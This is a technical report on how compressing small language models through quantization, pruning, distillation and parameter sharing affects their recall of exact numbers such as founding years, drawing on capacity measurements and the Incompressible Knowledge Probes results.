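# Factual errors in compressed small language models: how distillation, parameter sharing, pruning and quantization affect recall of exact numbers

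## How models are compressed, and what it takes to store an exact number

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the multipliers are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Small models have from a few hundred million to around ten billion weights, and the largest open ones have more than a trillion. A model has no separate database, so whatever it retains about the world is stored in its weights.

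Compression is any method that reduces the memory a model needs. A weight normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. According to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, storing each weight in 4 bits reduces this to 14.1 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. But compressed models tend to make more factual errors than the models they came from. Wrong numbers are among the hardest of these errors to notice, because a sentence with the wrong founding year or dose reads like a correct one.

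The relevant ability is closed-book recall, which means answering from the weights alone, without a document or search. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained models of four sizes to answer trivia questions this way. Scores on one standard question set rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion, though the questions covered facts in general, not numbers specifically. *NanoKnow* (2026), a test of small models, also found that scores rise with size. They rose sharply when the model received a passage containing the answer, though this gain shrank in relative terms as models grew. So a small model can often find an answer in a passage even when it cannot recall that answer from its weights.

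### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so most weights have to move to a nearby permitted value. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) describes the standard method. It takes a group of weights, often 128, and divides the largest absolute value by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. The result is the scale, the distance between neighbouring permitted values. The method then divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and stores the result. When the model runs, it multiplies the stored numbers by the scale to approximate the original weights.

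Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. With 4 bits, each weight is stored as an integer from −7 to 7, and neighboring integers represent values 0.1 apart (0.7 / 7). A weight of 0.234 is divided by 0.1 to give 2.34, rounded to 2, and restored as 0.2, which is about 15% too small. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127, the values are about 0.0055 apart (0.7 / 127), and the same weight is restored as roughly 0.2315, an error of about 1%. With 2 bits, the only integers are −1, 0 and 1, and the weight is restored as zero.

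One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 2.1, the 4-bit levels would lie 0.3 apart and 0.234 would come back as 0.3. Engineers therefore give each small group its own scale. Methods such as GPTQ also round a block of weights column by column, adjusting the remaining columns to offset the error so far. In *WinQ* (2026), the rounding error across a whole model amounts to 16% of the size of the weights at 4 bits and 70% at 1 bit. Each output sums over thousands of weights and many of the errors cancel, so a 16% rounding error does not mean that 16% of the facts are lost.

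Post-training quantization applies this rounding to a finished model without further training. It takes little compute, and most experiments on factual recall examine it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), for instance, used only this method in *Through a Compressed Lens*. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it.

*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that most implementations keep a full-precision copy of every weight during training and use the rounded version only when computing an output. In the same example, one training step might move a weight from 0.234 to 0.235. Both values round to 0.2 on the 4-bit grid, so a model that kept only the rounded weight would never change. The full-precision copy accumulates these small steps until the weight passes 0.25 and rounds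 to 0.3. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give the training procedure no direction in which to adjust the weights. The usual solution is to compute the adjustments as if no rounding had taken place.

Google gave Gemma 3 about 5,000 steps of quantization-aware training, with the unquantized model's probabilities as the target, and cut the loss in predictive quality by 54%. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, published in June 2026, describes a version of the small Gemma 4 E2B that needs one gigabyte. The parts that generate tokens have 2-bit weights, while what Google calls the core reasoning layers keep higher precision. The announcement gives no separate score for factual recall, so it is unclear how well this mix of precisions preserves exact numbers.

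### Pruning and parameter sharing

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a model, such as layers. The share of weights that it removes is the sparsity. (Scattered zeros save memory only if the storage format skips them, which is one reason to cut out whole blocks instead.)

The most obvious way to prune a model is to remove the weights closest to zero. If half the weights in the row 0.7, 0.234, −0.05 and 0.01 must go, this rule removes −0.05 and 0.01. Wanda, a widely used method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal that reaches it, then removes the weights with the smallest products. If the signal strength is 10 for −0.05 and 1 for the others, the products are 0.7, 0.234, 0.5 and 0.01, so Wanda removes 0.234 instead of −0.05. SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it deletes. In *Language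 model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 30% under Wanda and more than a hundredfold under pruning by size.

Wanda estimates signal strength from sample text, and Wang and Bagci used 128 passages of 512 tokens each. A weight that matters only for recalling the opening year of one obscure bridge will probably appear unused in a sample of that size. This is an inference from how the method works, not a measurement, but it is a reason to expect pruning to harm recall of rare facts.

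Parameter sharing saves memory by reusing weights. Each layer of a language model normally has its own weights, but a model with shared parameters, often called a looped model, runs the same layers several times. For example, six distinct layers run four times each give a depth of 24 with a quarter of the layer weights of a standard 24-layer model. Designers usually make this choice before training begins. Because sharing reduces memory but not computation, such a model might lose stored facts while keeping much of its ability to work through several steps, though this needs testing.

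### Distillation, entropy and KL divergence

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the output of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training text gives only the correct token at each position, while a teacher gives a probability for every token, so the student also learns that 1932 was a close alternative to 1931 and that "banana" was not. The student can be much smaller than the teacher. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), which covers looped networks that solve puzzles, one teacher has 6.82 million parameters and its student has 855,000. A student can learn only what comes up in its training text, so if that text never touches on when a bridge opened, the student won't learn the date from the teacher.

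Two quantities describe such sets of probabilities. Entropy is how spread out they are: multiply each probability p by log2(1/p) and add up the results, which gives a figure in bits. Suppose a model has to complete "The bridge opened in", and gives 1931 a probability of 0.5 and 1930 and 1932 a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. It would be zero if the model put everything on one year, and 2 bits if it spread its probability evenly over four. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, offer a handy translation: ask how many sides a fair die would need to be equally unpredictable. Here the answer is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 sides. (Many models split a year into several tokens, so in practice the choice extends over more than one step.)

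KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's. It is the sum of p log2(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. The sum is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities, and distillation commonly trains the student to make it small.

If compression swaps two probabilities in the example, so that 1931 has 0.25 and 1932 has 0.5, the divergence from the original is only 0.25 bits, but the most likely answer is now wrong. Another compressed model might give 1931 a probability of 0.9 and the other two years 0.05 each. Its divergence is much larger, at 0.74 bits, but its most likely answer is still correct. The error can't be detected from entropy either, because the model with the wrong year has the same entropy as the original, 1.5 bits.

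A compressed model could also get noticeably worse at numbers while its average perplexity or divergence hardly changed, because numbers can be a small share of the text. In the clinical records that Spithourakis and Riedel studied, only 4.3% of tokens were numeric.

### What a fact costs in bits

Bits also measure how much a model has to store. Picking out one of n equally likely values takes log2(n) bits, because each bit answers a yes-or-no question that can halve the possibilities. A coin toss takes 1 bit and a choice among eight options takes 3. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies this to founding years. If general knowledge narrows the year to a plausible era, say 1500 to 2025, around 500 candidates remain, and storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) treats every fact as a name, an attribute and a value. The number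 of bits then depends on the variety of possible values, so a passport number needs far more than a gender.

Nine bits is a small part of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li measured roughly 2 bits per parameter in well-trained models, so a million such years would take up about 4.5 million parameters, plus whatever is needed to link each year to the right name. But a model has to store a very large number of facts in the same weights, along with grammar and everything else.

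What happens when the space runs out? Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a limit for the simplest case, in which every fact has K equally likely answers and no fact gives a clue to any other. To keep the share of wrong answers down to D, a memory needs at least

log2(K) − h(D) − D · log2(K − 1)

bits per fact, where h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. Spread 160 bits over 50 facts and at least 1.1% of the answers must be wrong; spread them over 500 facts and the minimum is 65%, where blind guessing would give 90%. Putting 500 possible years into the formula shows that a memory with half the necessary 9 bits per fact must get at least 39% of the years wrong, even with the best possible encoding. Real models need not come near this ideal. Wang and colleagues also taught language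 models invented facts whose answers were digits from 0 to 9. Errors on facts the models had already seen rose as the number of facts grew, and they rose later when more weights were free to change. Those experiments crowded more facts into a fixed memory. Compression shrinks the memory around a fixed set of facts, which the formula treats as the same problem, though the experiments did not test it.

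The assumption that no fact gives a clue to any other holds better for exact numbers than for other knowledge. A model that has stored Uruguay's history as a Spanish colony, the names of its politicians and the language of neighbouring Argentina can give Spanish a probability of perhaps 0.95 as Uruguay's main language without having stored that fact. An outcome with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to store, so the fact adds only 0.07 bits. (The same inference fails for Suriname, where the official language is Dutch, unless the model has also stored something about Suriname's colonial past.) For a bridge's opening year, by contrast, knowing that the bridge has steel cables and carries a motorway might narrow the answer to the last 120 years, but the model can't infer the remaining 6.9 of the 9 bits and has to store them.

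Related facts probably offer some protection too. If compression damages the stored link between Uruguay and Spanish, the neighbouring facts still point to the right answer, but nothing else in the model points to the bridge's year. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, letting many questions depend on a few underlying facts delayed the point at which memory filled up. It is an inference that this also protects facts when someone compresses a finished model.

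An approximate number costs less than an exact one, as the same 500-year range shows:

| Precision | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 5 | 2.3 |
| Decade | 50 | 5.6 |
| Year | 500 | 9.0 |
| Day | about 182,600 | 17.5 |

Storing the exact year rather than just the decade takes another 3.3 bits, more than a third of the total. A memory with too little capacity could leave out those bits and still produce an answer that sounds right. This arithmetic doesn't show that language models do so. The limit above can't settle the question either, because it counts an error of one year the same as an error of a century.

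Some evidence suggests that models hold rough magnitude in an orderly way. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined the internal signals of Llama 2 13B as it processed questions about well-known people and places. Seven numbers extracted from those signals accounted for 91% of the variation in the birth years the model then gave, though the best fit for the elevation of places reached only 43%. Pushing the signals along one direction changed the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year from the correct 1902 to 1929 and later. If compression disturbs the same signals, near misses would be a natural result. This too is an inference, because Heinzerling and Inui did not test compressed models.

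### Recalling a number and calculating one

A model can recall that the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1890 only if that year is stored in its weights. It can work out that 17 times 24 is 408 even if that problem was not in its training data. Many practical questions require both recall and arithmetic. To say how old the Forth Bridge was in 1950, a model must recall 1890 and subtract it from 1950, and a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which step failed.

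Compression could affect factual recall and reasoning differently, but the two don't separate cleanly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited three layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, removing components of the weights that matter little on average over ordinary text. The method resembles pruning but is not a standard form of compression. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a source text. Its scores fell to 74–86% of the original on closed-book facts, 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy tasks and 3–16% on word-for-word recitation of memorised text. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model, ending in 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised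 sums, or that precise calculation may rely on narrow components that few other tasks use. Under either explanation, a wrong total after correct steps does not prove that the model forgot a fact, nor does correct arithmetic show that its facts are intact.

### Do exact numbers suffer more?

Published results disagree on whether compression harms factual recall more than other abilities. *UniComp* (2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation. Its quantized models kept more than 97% of their score on knowledge tests, and heavily pruned and distilled models also kept a large share, while reasoning scores fell much further. Wang and Bagci applied pruning, quantization and random damage to eight models and found instead that models lose rare answers before common ones, and that writing an answer is more easily disrupted than choosing it from a list.

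The tests may explain part of the conflict. A question with four options takes at most 2 bits to answer, so a model that retains only the decade can often pick the right year from a list. Writing the year without options takes all 9 bits. A model can therefore score well on multiple-choice tests even if it has lost many exact numbers. Wang and Bagci's experiments do not show how much recall of exact numbers is lost, because the recall tasks in which they tracked rare answers had words as answers, such as capital cities, and the number tasks required calculating sums or repeating a code from the prompt.

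A fair test has to separate two reasons that compressed models may get exact years wrong. One is that most exact years are rare, in which case models should get equally obscure names wrong just as often. The other is that recalling a year requires every one of its bits, and nothing else in the model can make up for a missing one. The cause may also differ by compression method. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) contrasts quantization, which alters weights that stay in place, with pruning, which can also remove components that would have helped repair the damage. The questions are whether compression damages exact numbers more than other knowledge and, if so, whether the cause is less precise weights, deleted weights, a student model that never learned the number, or too few distinct weights to store it.

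## Founding years across 93 open models

More than 200 of the 1,400 questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* ask for a year, which makes it one of the few large tests of how well language models recall exact numbers. Li put the questions to 201 models and fitted a line to 93 of them, all with published weights and known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Different teams trained these models on different text, and most are not compressed copies of one another, so the results show how recall differs between small and large models. Applying the results to a compressed large model is an inference.

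### How the test works

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its suggestions were easy whatever difficulty Li asked for, presumably because a model can only write questions about facts it has stored. The harder questions came from outside sources, with 557 from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 about computer scientists from publication records. The other 97 were manual or supplementary additions. Founding years are the largest category of Wikidata questions. The questions about computer scientists call for a person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, and include an invitation to say if the person is unfamiliar.

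The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, based on the answers of six reference models. Five of the models have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the largest is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. Each question goes into the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, or into tier 7 if all six fail. The year of Japan's Meiji Constitution (1889) is in tier 1, and the founding of Eliot, a town in Maine (1810), is in tier 5. The Battle of Hastings (1066) is in tier 3, so the model with 7.6 billion parameters failed to give the year.

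Li removed questions that a model could answer by rule, such as arithmetic on years, and names that several researchers share. Li also dropped about 15% of candidates because a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not. Li treats this as a sign of an ambiguous question, and it often is. But this filter also discards evidence against a link between size and recall, and one lucky guess by the smaller model can be enough to remove a question. The true link is therefore probably somewhat weaker than published.

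Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. Answers about computer scientists earn half a point if they name the right field without supporting detail. Wrong answers and refusals score zero, and a model's overall score is the average over the seven tiers. Based on a manual check, Li estimates the judge's error rate at 0.1–0.2%. Years should be especially easy to judge, since the judge only has to compare two numbers.

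The reference answers are a bigger problem. When Li checked obscure founding years against other sources, about 95% matched. For the George Eastman Museum, however, the question set gave 1905, the year the building dates from, instead of 1947, the year the museum was founded. After Li corrected the answers to five questions, all five moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because the judge had been marking correct responses wrong. Some questions have no single answer. *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a re-analysis of the first version of the test, gives the example of the University of Oxford, which received a royal charter in 1248 but had teaching by 1096. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Li later flagged 89 in a separate check and removed them, leaving 1,311.

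### How recall falls with size

The line that Li fitted is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(N),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. It predicts a score of 24% for a model with one billion parameters, 40% for ten billion and 56% for a hundred billion. Each tenfold reduction in size costs about 16 percentage points, and each halving costs about 5. The R-squared is 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts all the weights.) These scores cover facts in general, not just years.

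Models of similar size can score very differently. Qwen 2.5 7B scores 34% and Ministral 8B scores 46%; on the line, that gap corresponds to a fivefold difference in size. Training text and the tendency to refuse vary between developers, and larger models tend to train on more text, so the line does not isolate the effect of having fewer weights. The line is also based on parameter counts rather than bits, so measuring the effect of quantization requires asking quantized copies of one model the same questions.

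The work has also had little outside checking. Li is the only author, and produced the first version with AI agents in about four days without any review. Sturb and LawrenceC found that its code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Without that rule, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion. The current version doesn't penalize wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative. An AI coding agent also ran the experiments and did the writing for this version, while Li directed and reviewed the work. The estimates for closed models remain rough, but the comparisons below do not depend on them.

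Smaller models are less accurate in every tier listed here, but the drop is largest in the middle tiers. Across the 93 models, a tenfold reduction in size lowers accuracy by about 7 points in tier 1, 14 in tier 2, 28 in tier 3 and 30 in tier 4. The drop in tier 6 is only 8 points, because most open models recall few of those facts at any size. The table shows two open model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. Nearly all the rest are refusals.

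| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 81 / 17 | 48 / 51 | 9 / 89 | 1 / 97 | 1 / 97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 2 | 79 / 21 | 26 / 73 | 7 / 91 | 6 / 90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98 / 1 | 98 / 2 | 64 / 36 | 36 / 64 | 15 / 85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 / 8 | 60 / 20 | 13 / 42 | 5 / 24 | 0 / 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 / 2 | 88 / 7 | 31 / 23 | 7 / 22 | 2 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 81 / 4 | 57 / 9 | 22 / 4 |

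Part of this pattern results from defining the tiers with reference models of increasing size. But Gemma 3 and Llama, which include none of the reference models, lose the tiers in the same order.

Low scores in the hardest tiers are weak evidence of stored knowledge. Gemma 3 4B scores 13% in tier 7, while Gemma 3 27B scores 8%, and Li attributes some of the success in that tier to lucky guesses. Lucky guesses should be more common when the answer is a country or a field of research than when it is an exact year.

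### Confident errors and refusals

In tier 4, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both answer 7% of the questions correctly, but Gemma answers 91% incorrectly and Llama only 22%. Training largely determines how a model responds when it can't recall an answer, although size determines much of what it can recall.

How often a small model gives a wrong answer rather than a refusal can change greatly between generations. Li calculated this rate for OpenAI's small models on the questions they failed in tiers 5 to 7. GPT-4.1 mini gave a wrong answer in 98–99% of these cases, while GPT-5 mini and the even smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 3–4%.

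Within one family, smaller models make more errors on moderately obscure facts. In tier 3, the rate of wrong answers rises from 36% to 89% between the largest and smallest Gemma models in the table, and from 4% to 42% between the Llama models. Llama 3.2 1B makes the most errors in tier 3, at 42%, but only 6% in tier 5, where it refuses almost everything. The model may attempt an answer when the subject is familiar and refuse when it is not. The wording of the questions is a less likely explanation. Half of the tier 5 questions are about computer scientists and explicitly invite a refusal, but fewer than a third of the tier 6 questions are of that kind, and the error rate there is even lower, at 3%. If familiarity is the reason, the model's confident errors will cluster around facts it has partly learned, such as the founding year of a fairly well-known university.

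Refusals can prevent correct answers as well as errors. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of tier 5 questions correctly and 8% wrongly. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and answered 15% correctly and 1% wrongly. If the newer model had stored the same facts, refusing prevented about nine correct answers for every error it avoided. Li can't verify that it had, since a refusal looks the same whether or not the fact is in the weights. The same problem affects any comparison between an original model and its compressed copy, because if compression makes a model refuse more often, its score will fall even if it has lost no facts.

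### Years against names

The error rate reaches 37–47% on questions about years, against less than 1% on capital cities. This contrast exaggerates the difficulty of numbers, because the capital questions that Li gives as examples, such as those about Norway and France, are all in tier 1, while many of the year questions concern obscure museums, bridges and towns. Even a model with no particular trouble with numbers would do much worse on the year questions.

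A better comparison holds the subject's prominence roughly constant. Li measures prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject, and compares how often models get its name right with how often they get its founding or opening year right.

| Wikipedia editions | Questions | Names correct | Years correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 |
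| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 |

Years are harder to recall than names in every group, and the gap widens with fame. Li explains this by how often each fact appears in training text. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but only a few give the year it opened, so fame helps a model learn the name much more than the year.

There is another possible explanation, which is that the name questions and the year questions cover different kinds of things. Li also reports how far recall in each category lies above or below what the number of Wikipedia editions would predict, in percentage points:

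| Category | Names | Founding or opening years |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | +21.5 | +20.1 |
| Universities | +12.0 | +11.7 |
| Museums | −11.8 | −10.2 |
| Sports clubs | none | −14.4 |
| Bridges | none | −21.9 |
| Places | none | −31.0 |

For journals, universities and museums, names and years differ by less than 2 points. The categories that are hardest for models, given their prominence, have only year questions. Some of the gap between names and years may therefore come from comparing the names of journals with the founding dates of towns. If many of the most prominent subjects are towns, this could also explain why recall of years is lower in the most prominent group than in the middle one. The strength of this objection depends on whether Li used one prediction for both names and years or a separate one for each, which the paper does not specify. The top group has only 39 questions,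 so chance could also account for part of the 25-point gap.

The differences between categories have a more convincing explanation. Every reference to a journal article names the journal, usually with a year of publication, which can help narrow down the founding year. If a journal publishes one volume a year and a reference gives 1950 for volume 3, the journal began in 1948. A model that has seen many such references may reconstruct the date without having stored it as a separate fact, though Li did not test this. A town's founding year, by contrast, often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while most other text about the town concerns its weather, sport or transport. Towns, like Oxford's university, can also have several defensible founding dates, so some answers the judge marks wrong may be reasonable.

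Other results also suggest that frequency in the training text affects recall. For 78 questions with data on visits to the English Wikipedia article, recall had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of visits, and a much weaker one with the number of language editions. Models do best on subjects founded between 1900 and 1950, answering 40% correctly, compared with 25% for those founded before 1800 and 26% for those founded from 2000 onwards.

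### Is a plausible year especially tempting?

Li suggests that year questions produce so many wrong answers because a model that does not refuse tends to give any plausible four-digit number. This would make numbers a special case, because a model that would refuse to name an unfamiliar person might still produce a year. Li does not test the idea, but other results from the same experiments are relevant to it.

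Models that rarely refuse also make up names and other words. Gemma 3 27B answers 91% of tier 7 questions wrongly, and about half of that tier is about computer scientists. Even if it got every question in the other half wrong, it must have given a wrong field or false details for most of the computer scientists, despite being invited to say it did not know them. Li asked GPT-4o for the challenge titles from a Chinese hacking contest, and it produced the same five invented titles for nine different years.

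Years may also produce more wrong answers because they are hard to guess. A model that can place a museum's founding within the right 50 years and then picks a year at random will be wrong 98% of the time. If it picks at random among the 14 fields of computer science in the test, it will be wrong 93% of the time, and a guess at a mountain's country will often do better than that. Even a model with no special bias toward numbers, which guesses equally often on every kind of question, will therefore make the most errors on exact years, because it takes 9 bits to pick out a year.

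The evidence does not rule out that models are also less likely to refuse when the answer is a year. Testing this would require comparing how often the same model answers wrongly and how often it refuses, on years and on equally obscure names. Seeing how the results change with model size would be even more useful, but neither the paper nor its appendices split the year questions this way, and the tables for individual models combine all kinds of question. Li has released each model's responses, so others could calculate the split. The item-by-item results in AIMS's *IKP*, a Stanford listing of the test, cover 170 models but count refusals as wrong, so they could show whether small models miss more years but not whether those models guess or refuse.

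### Reasoning and newer models

Li compared 30 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning raised the score of 18 models, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. GPT-5 nano gained 0.7 points. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, as one would expect if reasoning can help a model find a stored fact but can't supply a missing one.

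The largest gain, 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, seems to come mostly from fewer refusals. On tier 5 questions, reasoning raised the model's share of correct answers from 34% to 84% and its share of wrong answers from 2% to 12%. So the model had stored many of the facts that it did not give without reasoning.

Reasoning can also change which number a model gives. When asked for the year of the failed Ottoman siege of Vienna, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 1529 without reasoning and 1683 with it. The reference answer is 1683, but the sieges of 1529 and 1683 both failed. Reasoning probably led the model to switch to the more famous siege rather than to recall a year it had missed.

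Could better training methods let small models hold more facts? According to the so-called Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months. Over a year, that would let a model match one about eleven times its size. Li tested whether this holds for facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The test fits each model's score to its size and its release date together. In this sample, a tenfold increase in size adds 14.9 points. If the law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should therefore improve by

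14.9 × log10(2) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points per month.

The measured improvement was 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The top of that range is 4 points a year, roughly the gain from making a model 80–90% larger. The data are therefore consistent with a modest improvement, but not with anything close to the Densing Law. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points per month.

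Sturb and LawrenceC also found no improvement close to the law's prediction in the first version of the test, which penalised wrong answers and so favoured models that refuse. This counts against the possibility that newer models' more frequent refusals hide an improvement in what they have stored. They add that the law was never meant to cover factual recall. A small model released in 2026 may reason as well as a much larger one from 2023, but these results suggest that it recalls only about as many facts as a 2023 model of its own size. Li did not run the test on years separately, so this conclusion is about facts in general.

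### Shared wrong answers

Two models can have the same score and still make different mistakes. Li compares mistakes by taking the questions in tiers 5 and 6 that both models answered wrongly, excluding refusals, and counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. For pairs of models from different developers, the median rate is zero and the mean is 2%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably have the same weights, gave the same wrong answer to 56% of 41 such questions.

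Models of different sizes within a family behave almost like unrelated ones. Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B both got the same 334 questions wrong, but they gave the same wrong answer to only 4% of them. For the 1B and 4B versions, the figure was 0.6% of 349. When both models lack a fact, the smaller one therefore usually makes a different mistake instead of repeating the larger one's.

The measure has two weaknesses. It needs many shared errors, but some comparisons between models from different developers use as few as ten. Further training can also change a model's wrong answers while leaving most of its knowledge intact. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B builds on Llama 3.1 70B, and the two answer largely the same obscure questions correctly, but they shared only one of 12 wrong answers.

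For compressed models, the same count could separate errors inherited from the original model from those introduced by compression. A quantized copy starts from the original's weights, so it should often repeat the original's wrong answers. Questions that only the copy gets wrong would show the damage from compression. Li did not make this comparison. When the answers are years, it would also need a measure of how far apart the two models' answers are.

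## Counting stored facts with invented biographies

A test on real founding years can't show whether a small model lost a year or never learned it, because nobody knows how often each year appeared in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing people, choosing each person's details at random, and training new models only on the resulting biographies. General knowledge doesn't help a model guess random details, so any accuracy above chance must come from what it stored. Because every detail comes from a list of known length, the experimenters also know exactly how much information there is to store.

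### From loss to bits

Each person has a name, which is one of 160 million possible combinations, and six attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The birth date accounts for a third of the total bits, with 3.6 for the month, 4.8 for the day (dates stop at the 28th) and 7.6 for the year. It is the only numeric attribute, so capacity figures from this test describe facts in general rather than numbers alone.

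Software turns the attributes into short biographies, choosing among 50 wordings for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. In the main experiments the model sees each person's facts 1,000 times. The software then runs the model over the biographies once more and records the probability it gives to each correct value. The loss is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. Its unit is the nat, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The capacity in bits per parameter is

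R = N × [log2(N₀ / e^p₁) + log2(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the 160 million possible names and S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations (2 to the power of 47.6). The average loss on a person's name is p₁, and p₂ is the average loss on all six attributes added together. Each logarithm is the number of bits in the facts minus the number of bits about which the model is still uncertain.

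A model that has learned nothing about birth years gives each of the 200 years the same probability, so it has 7.64 bits of uncertainty and gets no credit. A model that gives the correct year a probability of 0.5 has one bit of uncertainty left and gets 6.64 bits of credit. Credit is negative when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability than blind guessing would. For example, blind guessing gives the correct month a probability of one in 12, so a model that puts almost all its probability on the wrong months and gives the correct one only one in 1,000 loses 6.4 bits.

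Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold the attributes of about 42 million people, at 47.6 bits each. The model also has to store which of the possible names are in the dataset, which takes about 2 more bits per person and lowers the figure to around 40 million.

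Stored facts are useful only if the model can use them to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asking about the other half. Most models could answer questions about nearly everything they had memorised, but those filled to their limit failed on about a sixth of it. This depended on varying the wording of each person's biography. In their earlier work, models trained on a single fixed biography per person could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it.

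Models stored two bits per parameter only under ideal conditions. When they saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, so a rare fact needs twice as many parameters as a common one. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about other random people, each of whom came up less than once on average. After 100 exposures, capacity for the useful biographies was up to 20 times lower than without the extra text. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. An obscure museum's founding year is rare and surrounded by unrelated text, so storing it probably takes far more than the 4.5 parameters that 9 bits would ideally need.

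Other researchers have since used the test. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to models that reuse their layers.

### Two bits or 3.6?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every token contained 11 bits and there was no pattern to learn. To count the bits stored, they subtracted the uncertainty left after training from the total information in the strings. As the number of strings grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision was not used for storage. This fits the finding below that models can do without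 much of their precision.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures capacity for memorised text, while the figure of 2 bits measures capacity for facts. The random-string measurement counts every token, and the model only has to continue a string it has seen in exactly that form. The biography formula counts only names and attributes, although the model must also learn how the sentences work and produce each value in any wording. Applying the 3.6-bit figure to biographies, at 47.6 bits each, would suggest that a billion parameters can hold 76 million of them, almost twice what the direct measurements support.

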